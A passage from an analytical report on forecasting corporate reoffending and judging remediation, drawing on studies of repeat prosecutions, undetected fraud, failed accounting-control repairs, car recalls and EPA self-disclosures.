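| Claypool | 38 | At most 495 companies with a DPA or NPA | 1992–2019 | A later federal criminal case, any offence | At least 7.7% |
| Monaco | Not given | "Significant" criminal settlements | "Recently", as of 2021 | An earlier settlement by the same company, any offence | 10–20% of settlements |
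| Today's General Counsel | 13 | 240 companies | To September 2021 | A second foreign-bribery case | 5.4% |
| McBride and Fetzer | About 20 | Not given | To the end of 2022 | More than one foreign-bribery settlement | About 8% if the total was still near 240 |
| FREE Policy Briefs | 89 | 510 fined cartel members | 1998–2014 | More than one cartel fine | 17% |
| FREE Policy Briefs | 10 | The same 510 | 1998–2014 | A new cartel after an investigation | 2% |
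| FREE Policy Briefs | 5 | The same 510 | 1998–2014 | A new cartel after a fine | 1% |
| Files and colleagues | 38 in every 100 | Restating companies | 2002–2008 | A second restatement | 38% |
| Egan and colleagues | 27 in every 100 | Registered advisers with a record | Careers up to 2015 | A second misconduct entry | 27% |

The last column mixes companies, settlements and people, so an average of it would not be meaningful. The three cartel rows cover the same companies over the same years, yet the highest figure is almost eighteen times the lowest.

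Even within a single row, unequal follow-up makes the rate hard to interpret. In Lund and Sarin's data, a company that first faced charges in 2002 had sixteen years to return to the list, while one that first faced them in late 2018 had a few weeks. As a rough correction, if first cases were spread evenly over the eighteen years and each company's risk stayed constant, an annual risk of about 2.4% would produce the observed 18.7%. At that annual risk, about 11% of companies would return to the list within five years and 21% within ten. If the risk is highest soon after the first offence, as it is for financial advisers, the five-year figure should be somewhat higher.

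Size distorts the comparison between companies. Of Claypool's 38 repeaters, 36 had at some point been among the 2,000 largest public companies in the world. Lund and Sarin also found that repeaters were much larger than one-time offenders. A bigger company has more places where a violation can occur. If a firm with one office has a 1% chance each year of a violation that prosecutors discover, a company with fifty such offices, each run equally well, has about a 40% chance each year of at least one.

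Lund and Sarin also suggest that fines may be too small to deter repeat offenders. Repeat offenders paid larger fines on average, $256 million against $122 million, but these came to only 0.22% of their assets, compared with 16.84% for one-time offenders. Lund and Sarin acknowledge that large companies may also be harder to police, and that prosecutors may prefer famous defendants. These explanations could all be true, and the data can't show how much each contributes. Forecasters can still avoid applying a large company's rate of reoffending to a small one. Public Citizen reports that about 70% of the 4,946 organisations that federal prosecutors pursued successfully between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, and only about 6% had 1,000 or more. Few of them would appear in a study of public companies, and a small firm that closes after its conviction has no later record.

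A count of repeats also weights trivial and ruinous violations equally, so two companies with one repeat each may have done very different amounts of harm. In *Fraud Power Laws*, a study of misstated accounts, the largest fifth of misstatements made up 92% of the total amount misstated.

### Offences that nobody detects

All of these rates depend on somebody catching the second offence. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct*, set out why better statistics can't solve the problem alone. Records of caught companies reveal which kinds of company get caught. To learn which kinds cheat, a researcher also needs to know, or assume, how likely a cheat is to get caught:

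share that cheats = share that cheats and gets caught ÷ chance that a cheat gets caught

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated that chance from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely. Journalists and investors were also scrutinizing these companies. The study included only frauds that had begun before the collapse, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

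Dyck and colleagues' main assumption is that Andersen's clients had cheated about as often as other companies. Earlier studies had found no difference in strictness between Andersen and other auditors, and Dyck and colleagues checked this again in their own sample. If so, any excess of frauds that came to light among Andersen's clients reflects better detection. For instance, if three frauds surfaced per hundred Andersen clients and one per hundred other companies, ordinary scrutiny would be catching at most a third of frauds.

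The study's best estimate is that 33% of frauds are detected, with a likely range of 24% to 45%. This is an upper limit, because even the intense scrutiny of Andersen's clients presumably missed some frauds. The study concludes that 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%. These frauds are alleged, since the cases settled before any court ruled on intent. Under a looser definition that counts any misreporting beyond clerical error, the figure is 41%. *Fraud Power Laws* cites another estimate, that between 10% and 22% of firms misreport each year.

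Lund and Sarin approached hidden misconduct from another direction, by looking for reports that don't depend on prosecutors. They used three:

- Banks' own reports of suspicious transactions involving insiders rose between 2012 and 2019.
- Consumer complaints to the federal financial-protection bureau rose between 2014 and 2019 in every category except mortgages.
- Whistleblower tips to the securities regulator rose between 2011 and 2018.

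People may simply have become more willing to report misconduct, especially once tips could earn large rewards. Lund and Sarin reply that if people had become more familiar with the complaints system, mortgage complaints should have risen too, but they fell. The proxies don't track individual companies over time, so they can't be used to calculate a repeat rate. They do suggest that misconduct may have been growing while prosecutions declined. If so, counts based on prosecutions have become less complete.

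The true reoffending rate is higher than the recorded one because some offences go undetected. If prosecutors catch a third of new offences, a recorded five-year rate of 11% means that 33% of companies offended again. Companies with a record probably attract more attention, and if prosecutors catch two thirds of their new offences, the true rate is about 17%.

Late discovery of old offences inflates repeat rates, however, and this can outweigh the effect of undetected offences. Among the European cartel members, the number of repeat offenders fell from 89 to 10 when only new offences that came after an investigation were counted. If the same proportion held for public companies, the recorded 11% would fall to a little over 1% for offences that began after the first case. Even if only one in three offences were detected, the true rate would be about 4%. Cartels are probably an extreme case,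 because a company can belong to many at once. Still, it would be a mistake to triple a published repeat rate to estimate the chance that a reformed company will offend again.

The comparison group of companies with clean records also includes some whose misconduct has not been discovered. If one large company in ten is committing fraud in any given year, there are many such companies, and a company's record distinguishes good companies from bad ones less reliably than the counts suggest.

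### Choosing a starting rate

A forecaster's starting estimate should depend on the question. The ranges below are judgements based on the counts and rough corrections above, and they apply when the forecaster knows nothing else about the company.

| Event to forecast | Starting range | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Any new federal criminal case against a large public company within five years | 8–15% | Some cases will concern old conduct |
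| The same, within ten years | 15–25% | Assumes a fairly steady risk |
| Another foreign-bribery case, over the whole period on record | 5–8% | Enforcement has weakened since 2025 |
| A new cartel, started after an investigation and later detected | 1–2% | Cartels take years to surface |
| A second restatement within several years | 35–40% | Includes honest errors and unfinished first corrections |
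| A new offence of any kind within five years, detected or not, begun after the first case | 4–33% | Depends on two poorly known quantities |

The choice of count should depend on the decision being made. A lender who would lose money if a borrower faced new charges needs the first row, regardless of when the conduct took place. An investor who relies on a company's published profits needs the restatement rate, because a wrong figure does the same damage whether it comes from fraud or a botched correction. A customer of the car-repair chain wants to know whether it will overbill again, whether or not it is caught. No count measures that directly. The last row comes closest, but it covers any offence and draws on far larger companies.

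A record like HSBC's can show two repeat offences or none, depending on how a repeat is defined and what period is covered, so it is best to settle both before looking at the company's own history.

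## Accounting fixes: fast repairs compared with slow ones

Accounting controls provide the most direct evidence on speed. An American company must disclose when it finds a material weakness in its controls, and later when it considers the weakness repaired. Researchers can measure the time between the two disclosures and check whether the repair lasted. Companies that reported the fastest repairs later had to correct their accounts somewhat more often than those that took about a year.

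Material weaknesses are common enough to study in large numbers. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2025) found them in 279 (8%) of the 3,502 annual reports filed in 2023/24.

### From weakness to "fixed"

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, a company's chief executive and finance chief must certify every quarter whether its controls work. Once a year, management must also publish a full assessment of its accounting controls, and at larger companies the outside auditor gives its own opinion. Imdieke (2016), in *Failed Remediation of Material Weaknesses*, a doctoral dissertation, describes how a company deals with a weakness under these rules:

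1. It finds the weakness and judges how serious it is. If a material weakness still exists at the end of the financial year, the annual report must disclose it.
2. It changes something. It may hire accountants, install new software or have a second person review each calculation.
3. It runs the new control for long enough to test it. A check that staff perform every day soon produces enough evidence, but one that they perform only when closing the books may need a quarter or more.
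4. It states in a quarterly or annual filing that its controls now work.

No rule sets a minimum length for the third step, so management largely decides when it has tested enough. Auditors don't always catch a premature claim that a flaw is fixed. In 2011, inspectors found that Ernst & Young had accepted some flaws as repaired based on steps the client had not yet taken. A company can pay for a voluntary audit of a repair, but according to the PCAOB, the auditor's opinion covers only the named weakness on a chosen date, not the company's controls as a whole.

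The airline AirTran is one of Imdieke's examples of a failed repair. In its annual report for 2005, it disclosed that it had too few accounting staff and too little expertise, and by mid-2006 it had also disclosed a weakness in its accounting for fuel. It filled the empty posts, appointed a chief accounting officer for the airline, trained its staff and began checking fuel costs every month. In a quarterly filing that November, it said it had repaired the weaknesses. Nine months later it restated its accounts for 2004 to 2006 because of errors in passenger revenue. On the same day it corrected its latest quarterly fuel costs by about $2.4 million.

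### How many repairs failed

Imdieke looked for companies that reported a material weakness in one year between 2004 and 2013 and a clean assessment in the next. He found 1,606 such repairs with enough data to study, counting a company twice if it did this twice. He classed a repair as failed if the company later restated its accounts for the repaired year or any of the next three. By that definition, 297, or 18.5%, failed.

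That is about half the rate at which restating companies restate again. One reason is that many companies with a material weakness have never published a wrong figure.

Imdieke describes the failure rate as "up to" 18.5%, because a later restatement may have nothing to do with the original weakness. In 165 cases, or 10% of repairs, the company restated the repaired year itself. In 109 cases, or 7%, the reason for the restatement clearly matched the weakness. But the rate excludes failures that came to light after Imdieke's search ended in March 2015. Restatements came 28 months after the repaired year on average, so the cutoff probably helps explain why the failure rate was 31% for repairs made in 2010 and only 7% for those made in 2013.

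### A few months compared with a year

To study timing, Imdieke read companies' disclosures about their repairs. He paired 264 failed repairs with 264 successful ones, matching companies by industry, year and severity class of the weakness, and choosing those with similar assets. Some companies had declared the repair complete early, either in the filing that disclosed the weakness or in a quarterly filing soon afterwards. The others had waited for the next annual report. Companies that declared early made up 41% of the failures and 29% of the successes.

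Imdieke reports that, after adjusting for other differences, companies that waited were 10.3% less likely to fail. The figure is in percentage points because it is an average marginal effect, the average change in predicted probability when one feature of a company changes. The raw numbers from the matched sample confirm this reading, since 58% of the early announcers failed, compared with 45% of the companies that waited. The adjustment reduces that 13-point gap to 10.3 points.

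A forecaster can't simply subtract 10.3 points from the base rate of 18.5%. Half of the matched sample failed only because Imdieke chose equal numbers of failures and successes. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem, because it uses the share of early announcers within each group:

likelihood ratio = 40.9% ÷ 29.2% = 1.40

odds of failure before = 18.5 ÷ 81.5 = 0.227

odds of failure after = 0.227 × 1.40 = 0.318

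Odds of 0.318 correspond to a 24% probability of failure for early announcers. For companies that waited, the ratio is 59.1 ÷ 70.8, or 0.83, and the probability falls to 16%. An early announcement is therefore a mildly bad sign. In a sample of this size, chance alone could easily have moved the early announcers' ratio. A range of about 1.1 to 1.8 would fit the data, which would put their probability of failure between 20% and 29%.

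Imdieke picked the 264 successes to resemble the failures, so they came from larger companies, with more severe weaknesses, than the rest of the 1,309 repairs that lasted. If companies with milder problems tend to announce earlier, early announcers make up more than 29% of all successes. If their share were 35%, for instance, the ratio would fall to 1.17 and the probability of failure to 21%. The ratio of 1.40 best suits a forecaster who has already adjusted the starting estimate for the company's size, its industry and the severity of its weakness.

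The published version of this research, *The Role of Timing and Management's Remediation Actions in Preventing Failed Remediation* (Imdieke, 2022), also found that repairs failed less often when companies took longer and did more. Executives and directors were more likely to leave after a failed repair. According to an article by Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, where Imdieke teaches, the newer sample ran from 2004 to 2018, and repairs declared complete in less than a year were significantly more likely to fail. Imdieke told the college that the time taken made the biggest difference.

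### What the company changed

The dissertation also tested whether thorough repairs lasted better. Imdieke sorted repairs into three kinds:

- spending outside the company, which meant hiring consultants
- spending inside it, on staff, training or new systems
- better procedures and reviews

Among the successes, 67% had used at least two of the three kinds, compared with 53% of the failures. After adjustment, companies that used at least two were 15.8 percentage points less likely to fail.

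Imdieke's percentages also contain a stronger sign of failure, which the dissertation doesn't discuss. Subtracting the companies that used one or more of the three kinds of repair leaves about 30 failures and 13 successes. These companies had declared a problem fixed without reporting any step that Imdieke could classify. The numbers are small, but the likelihood ratio is 2.3, the furthest from 1 of any sign in the table.

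| What the company disclosed | Share of failures | Share of successes | Likelihood ratio | Chance of failure, starting from 18.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared fixed before the next annual report | 41% | 29% | 1.40 | 24% |
| Declared fixed in the next annual report | 59% | 71% | 0.83 | 16% |
| Repairs of at least two kinds | 53% | 67% | 0.80 | 15% |
| Repairs of one kind or none | 47% | 33% | 1.41 | 24% |
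| No repair of any of the three kinds | 11% | 5% | 2.3 | 34% |

A forecaster shouldn't multiply the ratios for timing and thoroughness, because companies that waited also tended to do more. But Imdieke's statistical model includes both signs, and each is still associated with fewer failures, so neither is just a proxy for the other.

Companies whose repairs lasted were more likely to have taken certain steps. About 40% of them had strengthened their reviews of staff's work, compared with 25% of the others. The gaps were smaller for training (31% against 22%) and new control systems (14% against 7%). About 45% of both groups had added or retained staff. Extra accountants may not help much if nobody changes the procedure that produced the error. AirTran had taken several of these steps, including training and monthly reviews, and its repair still failed.

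Imdieke's data fit the prediction that thoroughness matters most for later errors of the same kind. When he counted only the failures whose cause matched the original weakness, both thoroughness and waiting were more strongly associated with success. Only 95 failures in the matched sample had such a cause, so the stronger associations could be due to chance.

### Pressure to look repaired

Imdieke also found that repairs failed more often at companies where large professional investors, such as pension funds, held more of the shares, and at companies with heavy debts. Imdieke interprets the first result as pressure to restore credibility and the second as a sign of financial distress. Either could have given managers a reason to claim that controls worked when they didn't.

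The effects were modest. Imdieke combined several features into one score for investor pressure and another for distress. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies) in the pressure score was associated with a 3.5-point rise in the probability of failure, and the same increase in the distress score with a 2.7-point rise.

Pressure doesn't seem to have led managers to rush. Companies with a high score for investor pressure were slightly more likely than others to wait for the annual report to announce their repairs, and distress had almost no connection with timing. Companies in distress may instead lack the money for a proper repair, a possibility Imdieke also raises.

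Investor pressure could also be associated with failed repairs because professional investors watch a company closely, which makes its errors more likely to come to light. Two other results in the dissertation support this explanation: failures were more common among clients of the four largest audit firms and among companies whose auditors had examined their controls. Imdieke finds this surprising and suggests that auditors may be poor judges of whether a repair has worked, but it would be expected if more scrutiny exposes more errors.

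Companies that had recently restated their accounts probably had the most credibility to restore, but their repairs were no more likely to fail than other companies'. The evidence that pressure leads to false repairs is therefore weaker than the evidence on timing.

### Other explanations for the timing result

Imdieke matched companies only roughly on severity. He sorted weaknesses into two classes, and 82% of the matched companies fell into the more severe one, so differences in severity could have affected the comparison. But early announcers looked worse, and if they more often had easy problems, they should have looked better than they are.

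Companies must disclose material weaknesses but not lesser flaws, so a company could make a small improvement, decide that the weakness was no longer material and stop reporting it. Imdieke told the Mendoza College of Business that the study can't rule this out. If this happens often, some early announcements reflect relabelling, which would be a form of decoupling.

Closer scrutiny might explain the result on investors, but it explains the timing result less well. The companies that waited paid higher audit fees for their size and were more often clients of the largest audit firms. If closer scrutiny exposes more errors, these companies should have had more restatements, but they had fewer.

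Auditors may still account for part of the advantage of waiting. They audit annual reports but not necessarily quarterly ones, so a company that waits for the annual report has usually had an outsider look at its accounts before it declares success. Imdieke acknowledges that the effect of waiting is hard to separate from the effect of the audit. However, every company in the sample eventually received a clean annual assessment, including the early announcers. Waiting was also associated with fewer failures among the 412 cases in which an auditor had examined the controls. The other 116 cases showed no such pattern, but they were too few to be conclusive.

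The most serious difficulty, which matching can't remove, is the use of restatements to measure failure. A company can restate a year's accounts because of an error it made before the repair, and a good repair can expose that error. AirTran's restatement reached back to 2004, two years before the company declared its controls fixed. If companies that repaired their controls quickly also found their old mistakes sooner, some of the restatements counted as failures would be signs that the repair worked.

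Restatements also don't capture repairs that failed without anyone noticing, and a clean assessment of internal controls is little help in finding them. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls*, used confidential inspection data to study why companies often report no weakness before they restate. One significant reason was that auditors had not identified the relevant controls to examine.

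Given these doubts, the timing result supports making a forecast slightly more pessimistic when a company is quick to claim success. It does not show that waiting causes repairs to last, because a company that waits may be more careful in everything it does.

### Companies that take years

This doesn't mean delay is a good sign in general. Imdieke compared companies that took a few months to fix a weakness with companies that took about a year, and many take longer. He began with 5,527 yearly reports of a weakness. After 65% of them, the company either reported a weakness again the next year or disappeared from the data.

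In 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled cases against four companies that had reported weaknesses in their financial reporting controls for years without fixing them. According to WilmerHale's *Recent Enforcement Actions Underscore Importance of Timely Remediating Material Weaknesses in ICFR* (2019), some took years to finish the repairs even after the SEC contacted them, and one was still working on them when it settled. The companies paid between $35,000 and $200,000. One of them, the food company Lifeway, reported weaknesses in each of ten years and announced three restatements in that time, according to Mondaq's *When it comes to ICFR the SEC will not tolerate*. In several of those years, it had hired an outside consultant to help plan the repairs.

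Statistical studies also link long delays to worse accounts. *Material weakness remediation and earnings quality* (Bedard, Hoitash and colleagues, 2012) found that abnormal accruals increased when a weakness of any type went unrepaired for two years. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before or after the cash changes hands. They are abnormal when the company's business doesn't explain them, which can indicate error or manipulation.

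In earlier research that Imdieke reviews, companies that failed to repair their weaknesses had more pervasive weaknesses and more complex operations than companies that succeeded. They later faced higher audit fees and borrowing costs, and their auditors were more likely to resign. Some probably neglected the repair, while others had a harder job, and the consequences alone don't distinguish the two groups.

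Goh (2009), in *Audit Committees, Boards of Directors and Remediation of Material Weaknesses*, asked which companies repair quickly. The study followed 208 larger companies that had disclosed weaknesses between July 2003 and December 2004, just before full assessments of controls became compulsory for them. Goh sorted them by the auditor's first two annual opinions on their controls:

- 76 were fast, with two clean opinions.
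- 73 were slow, with a bad opinion followed by a clean one.
- 59 had not repaired their weaknesses by the second opinion.

Companies repaired their weaknesses sooner if they had more independent directors or a larger audit committee (the group of directors that oversees the accounts). Committee members' experience of running companies was associated with faster repair, but their accounting experience was not. Goh suggests that supervising the work matters more than technical knowledge. Companies that appointed an experienced new finance chief within a year were also faster. Severe weaknesses, low profits and foreign operations all slowed repair considerably.

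Goh also checked whether the fast companies had good boards only because they had improved them after finding the weakness. All three groups had strengthened their boards and audit committees by similar amounts in nearly every respect, so later improvements don't fully explain the difference. Mitra and Hossain (2011), in *Corporate governance attributes and remediation of internal control material weaknesses*, likewise found that companies repaired weaknesses faster where boards and large shareholders monitored managers effectively.

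These results support the idea that speed can reflect good internal oversight, but they provide little evidence about how long repairs last. One clue in Goh's study comes from five companies that had a clean first opinion and a bad second one, which Goh counted among the 59. Adding them to the 76 fast companies makes 81 that seemed to have repaired their controls by the first opinion, and 6% of those received a bad opinion a year later. Goh attributes this to weaknesses that already existed at the first opinion but went undetected.

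Goh's findings are compatible with Imdieke's because the two studies compare different speeds. Companies that counted as fast in Goh's study had repaired their controls in time for a full audit, and many of them would count as slow in Imdieke's. Together, the studies suggest that the most reassuring repair takes long enough to be tested properly, perhaps a year, but not several years.

### Whether accounts improve after a restatement

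If reversals generally led to better conduct, accounts should improve after restatements. *A re-examination of accruals quality following restatements* (Herly, Bartholdy and Thinggaard, 2020) tested this with 1,534 companies that each restated once between 2000 and 2014. It measured how closely each company's accruals matched its cash flows, and compared the change with that in a control group of similar companies.

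The restating companies improved no more than the control group, even when the restatement involved fraud or an investigation by the regulator. The study covered only companies that had restated once, and leaving out repeat offenders should have made an improvement easier to find.

Only the companies whose share prices fell most on the announcement improved more than the control group. Herly and colleagues conclude that companies take measurable corrective action only when investors regard a restatement as very severe. This fits the argument that a company has little reason to spend money on fixing problems when a scandal costs it little. But the worst accounts have the most room to improve, and an unusually bad year tends to precede a better one whatever the company does, so the share-price fall may not have caused the change.

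An earlier study by Wiedman and Hendricks found that accounts did improve after restatements made between 1997 and 2003. Herly and colleagues think that companies' responses have changed because restatements have become less serious. Recent ones tend to cover fewer periods and are less likely to reduce profits. If they are right, restatements have become a weaker sign of reform as they have become more routine.

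### From accounting errors to scandals

Most material weaknesses are not scandals. Many involve no dishonesty, few customers hear about them, and companies usually disclose them because the law requires it, not because a journalist exposed them. A company that repairs its controls too hastily may just be overconfident. But a company that claims too soon to have stopped cheating customers may still be profiting from it, which gives it more reason to lie, and usually no annual audit checks the claim. An early claim of success could therefore be a worse sign after a scandal than in accounting, but these studies don't test that.

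In both situations, managers benefit from announcing that a repair has worked before anyone can tell whether it has. Imdieke's results are therefore most relevant to a company's claims about remediation, and much less relevant to the speed of its reversal.

These studies give no reason to fault the car-repair chain for cancelling its false charges within a week. Imdieke's measure of speed would run from the chain's disclosure of its faulty billing to its declaration that the new pay scheme and the photographs had solved the problem. If the chain declared this after two months, before anyone had compared a full quarter's bills with the parts fitted, it would resemble the companies that announced early. It would resemble the companies whose repairs more often lasted if it stopped the overbilling at once but waited a year to say that its reforms worked.

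## Recalls and self-reports: moving first compared with being forced

The law requires American companies to disclose material weaknesses, so the accounting studies can't show whether voluntary corrections work better than forced ones. Car recalls allow that comparison, because a carmaker can recall defective cars voluntarily or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, can force it to. By one measure, carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls. Factories that reported their own violations of environmental law later had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. But some of the recalls and reports that seemed voluntary were responses to pressure.

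### Carmakers' recalls from 1966 to 1999

*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) describes conflicting theories about whether ordering a company to correct a fault helps it learn. Some predict that a company that chooses to correct a fault will be more committed and analyse the problem more carefully, while a company under orders will react defensively and do what the order requires without changing how it works. Others predict the opposite, because an order can jolt a company out of its habits and make it search hard for the cause to avoid another surprise.

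Haunschild and Rhee tested these predictions on every recall between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States. Their method comes from research on learning curves, which show how performance improves with experience. A common form of the curve, applied to recalls, is:

rate of new recalls = starting rate × (number of past recalls)^−b

The exponent b measures how fast a carmaker learns. If b is zero, the carmaker learns nothing. If b is 0.32, each doubling of past recalls cuts the rate of new ones by 20%. Haunschild and Rhee treated voluntary and forced recalls as different kinds of experience and compared their effects on later recall rates.

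Companies learned more from voluntary recalls than from forced ones, with learning measured as a reduction in later forced recalls. Haunschild and Rhee attribute at least part of the difference to shallower learning after forced recalls.

Counting only later forced recalls can make a carmaker seem to have improved when it has only learned to act before the regulator does. Suppose two carmakers each sell cars with ten defects a year that need a recall. One recalls cars for eight of the defects itself and waits for an order on two, while the other acts on five and waits on five. The first has 60% fewer forced recalls, but its cars are just as faulty. Drivers still benefit from the earlier action, because they get their cars repaired without a dispute.

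The effect of choosing to recall also differed between generalists, which sell many kinds of car to a broad market, and specialists, which focus on a narrow part of it. The industry average may therefore be a poor guide to a particular company.

### Why "voluntary" can mean "before the order arrives"

A carmaker that expects a recall order can announce the recall first, which makes it look voluntary. Public pressure can also prompt a recall that looks voluntary. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that news coverage influenced manufacturers' voluntary recalls but not their involuntary ones, and only when the defects were severe. As with the Russian companies that the foreign press covered, the manufacturers' voluntary steps partly reflected how much attention they were getting.

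Carmakers also watch one another. Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* describes research by Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues, which found that some carmakers timed their recalls to limit the fall in their share price, causing unnecessary delays. Over 48 years, 73% of recalls came in clusters. A typical cluster formed after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with seven to eight recalls following the first. In August 2017, for example, Ford recalled cars with leaking fuel-tank valves, and Honda and Chrysler followed with their own recalls within days. A carmaker that holds back a recall until a competitor goes first will look quick to an observer who counts from the competitor's announcement instead of from the day the carmaker learned of the defect.

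Outsiders rarely know the day a company learned of a problem. General Motors has said that it knew of a problem with certain ignition switches as far back as 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*, but it didn't issue a recall notice until 2014. The company couldn't tell which older cars had received faulty switches as spare parts, so it chose to recall nearly 824,000 that might have them.

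Voluntary and forced recalls also differ in ways unrelated to willingness. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, studied recalls by the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998. The government tended to initiate recalls that were larger and less hazardous and involved older models and financially weak companies. Carmakers were more likely to initiate inexpensive recalls.

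This is a selection effect, and it probably favours the voluntary group. A company in financial trouble may resist a recall because it can't afford one, and may then lack the money to improve its cars. If so, part of the advantage Haunschild and Rhee found could come from financial health. Cost also affects what we can infer from a recall. A cheap voluntary recall is like the repair chain's refunds, because a company with no intention of changing could afford it too.

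### Severe defects took longer to recall

*Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (2017), by Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues, examined 381 investigations of possible defects in cars and found that carmakers took longer to issue a recall when the problem was more severe.

The explanation may be innocent. A fault that can cause a crash may be harder to trace than a broken warning light, and if engineers guess wrong, the company will have to recall the cars twice. But a severe defect also exposes the company to more lawsuits and worse publicity, which gives managers a reason to keep disputing the evidence.

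Either way, a simple comparison of fast and slow recalls would largely compare minor defects with severe ones. As with easy and hard problems, the fast group could then look better even if we can learn nothing about a company from its speed. The slow group could instead look better, because a severe defect may frighten a company into improving its engineering.

Rupp and Taylor's result seems to conflict with this one, since the recalls that carmakers initiated involved the more hazardous defects. Both results can be true if carmakers recall plainly dangerous defects before any investigation opens, and the severe defects still under investigation are mostly ones whose cause or existence they dispute. An observer should therefore judge willingness and speed separately, since a company can act without an order and still be slow, or act within days of receiving one.

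### Whether cars improve after a recall

A recall repairs cars already sold, but remediation would also change how the company designs and builds the next ones. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (2013), looked for such changes in 27 makes of car, such as Lexus and Volvo, between 1995 and 2011. They measured the size of each make's recalls against its sales in the previous year, and then followed three outcomes:

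- the number of problems that owners of new cars reported in the first 90 days, in the year after the recall
- injuries from accidents caused by faults in the vehicle, a year after that
- the number of recalls in that same later year

All three improved after larger recalls. The result for new cars is the most informative, because it covers models outside the recall and because a carmaker can't improve it just by announcing recalls before the regulator demands them.

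The improvements were small, however. Even an increase of one standard deviation in the size of a make's recalls, equal to about four times a year's sales, led to only 0.6 to 2.8 fewer problems per hundred new cars, depending on the calculation. The standard deviation of that measure was 28. Injuries fell by four to seven per million cars sold, from an average of about 70, and recalls fell by 0.3 or 0.4 a year, from an average of about seven.

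Kalaignanam and colleagues did not compare voluntary recalls with forced ones, so their results concern the size of a correction but not whether it was voluntary. They suggest that companies can easily dismiss a small recall as an aberration, while a large one forces them to look for the cause. That agrees with the accounting evidence, where only the restating companies whose share prices fell most steeply improved more than similar companies. Carmakers with more cash and higher profits also improved more, which strengthens the suspicion that financial health explains some of the apparent benefit of acting voluntarily.

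Car makes with a poor reputation for quality became more reliable after large recalls, but those with a good reputation showed no clear improvement. Kalaignanam and colleagues think a good reputation protects a company from blame and so weakens its motive to learn.

Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, found a different pattern in American recalls from 1975 to 1999. Companies with middling reputations reduced defects less than those with weak or strong ones. Rhee's explanation is that a company with a poor reputation can't easily blame bad luck, and one with an excellent reputation has a lot to lose. The two studies agree that a poor reputation can spur improvement but disagree about the effect of a good one, so a brand's good reputation is not enough reason to expect better conduct after a recall.

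Research on recalls has not settled how much companies learn from them. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a study of the food industry, describes earlier findings, including those of Haunschild and Rhee and of Kalaignanam and colleagues, as "mixed".

### Factories that reported themselves

A company that reports a violation nobody else has noticed gives stronger evidence that it is acting willingly than one that recalls a car while a regulator is asking questions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has encouraged such reports since 1995 through its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives the penalty if a facility discloses a violation within 21 days of discovering it, corrects it (usually within 60 days) and takes steps to prevent another. The facility must also check its own compliance systematically and find the violation before a regulator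 was likely to.

Self-reporting is a more costly signal, in the signalling-theory sense, than most. The facility pays for internal checks, and disclosure invites closer scrutiny from the regulator, which a facility with more to hide would rather avoid. Many other voluntary programmes require little more than a registration form. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a working paper by Toffel and Short (2008), reviews earlier studies of self-regulation, most of which found little connection with better compliance or performance.

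Toffel and Short followed facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. They matched each facility that had disclosed a violation with others that had not. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had identical numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed a violation.

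The main outcome was the number of "one-time releases", which are escapes of toxic chemicals outside normal operations, such as when a tank ruptures. About 5,600 of the facilities had the necessary records. Toffel and Short measured each facility's change from its own past, then compared the change among disclosers with the change among the others over the same years. This removes the effects of lasting differences between facilities, such as location, and of trends that affected all of them.

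After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer releases than if they had followed the comparison group's trend, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. The odds of having any release in a given year fell by 43%, which would lower a 50% chance to 36%. The two groups had similar trends in the two years before disclosure, which makes it less likely that the disclosers were already improving faster. The version that Toffel and Short published in 2011 found that disclosers improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance.

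These results don't show that willing corrections work better than forced ones. The comparison group was facilities that had not disclosed, whether or not they had anything to disclose, rather than facilities that a regulator had caught and ordered to reform. Nor can the study separate willingness from speed, because the policy set the same deadlines for everyone.

Some of the disclosures were also less spontaneous than they look. Earlier research had found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently paid them more attention, so Toffel and Short matched facilities on inspections. The EPA also ran campaigns urging particular industries to check themselves and report what they found.

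Another weakness is that facilities report their own releases. A manager who wanted to look reformed could leave some out, especially if inspectors came less often. But a facility that had started checking itself properly should notice more releases, which would make its record look worse. The study doesn't show which bias was larger.

### Clean records and continued inspection

The working paper also divided the facilities by their record. A record counted as clean if regulators had neither cited the facility for a violation nor taken enforcement action against it in the year of the match or the two years before. Each group of disclosers had its own comparison group with the same kind of record. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

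| Facilities that disclosed | Change in toxic releases | Plausible range | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 12% to 27% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean record | 23% fewer | 12% to 33% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one recent citation | 7% fewer | 20% fewer to 8% more | No detectable change |

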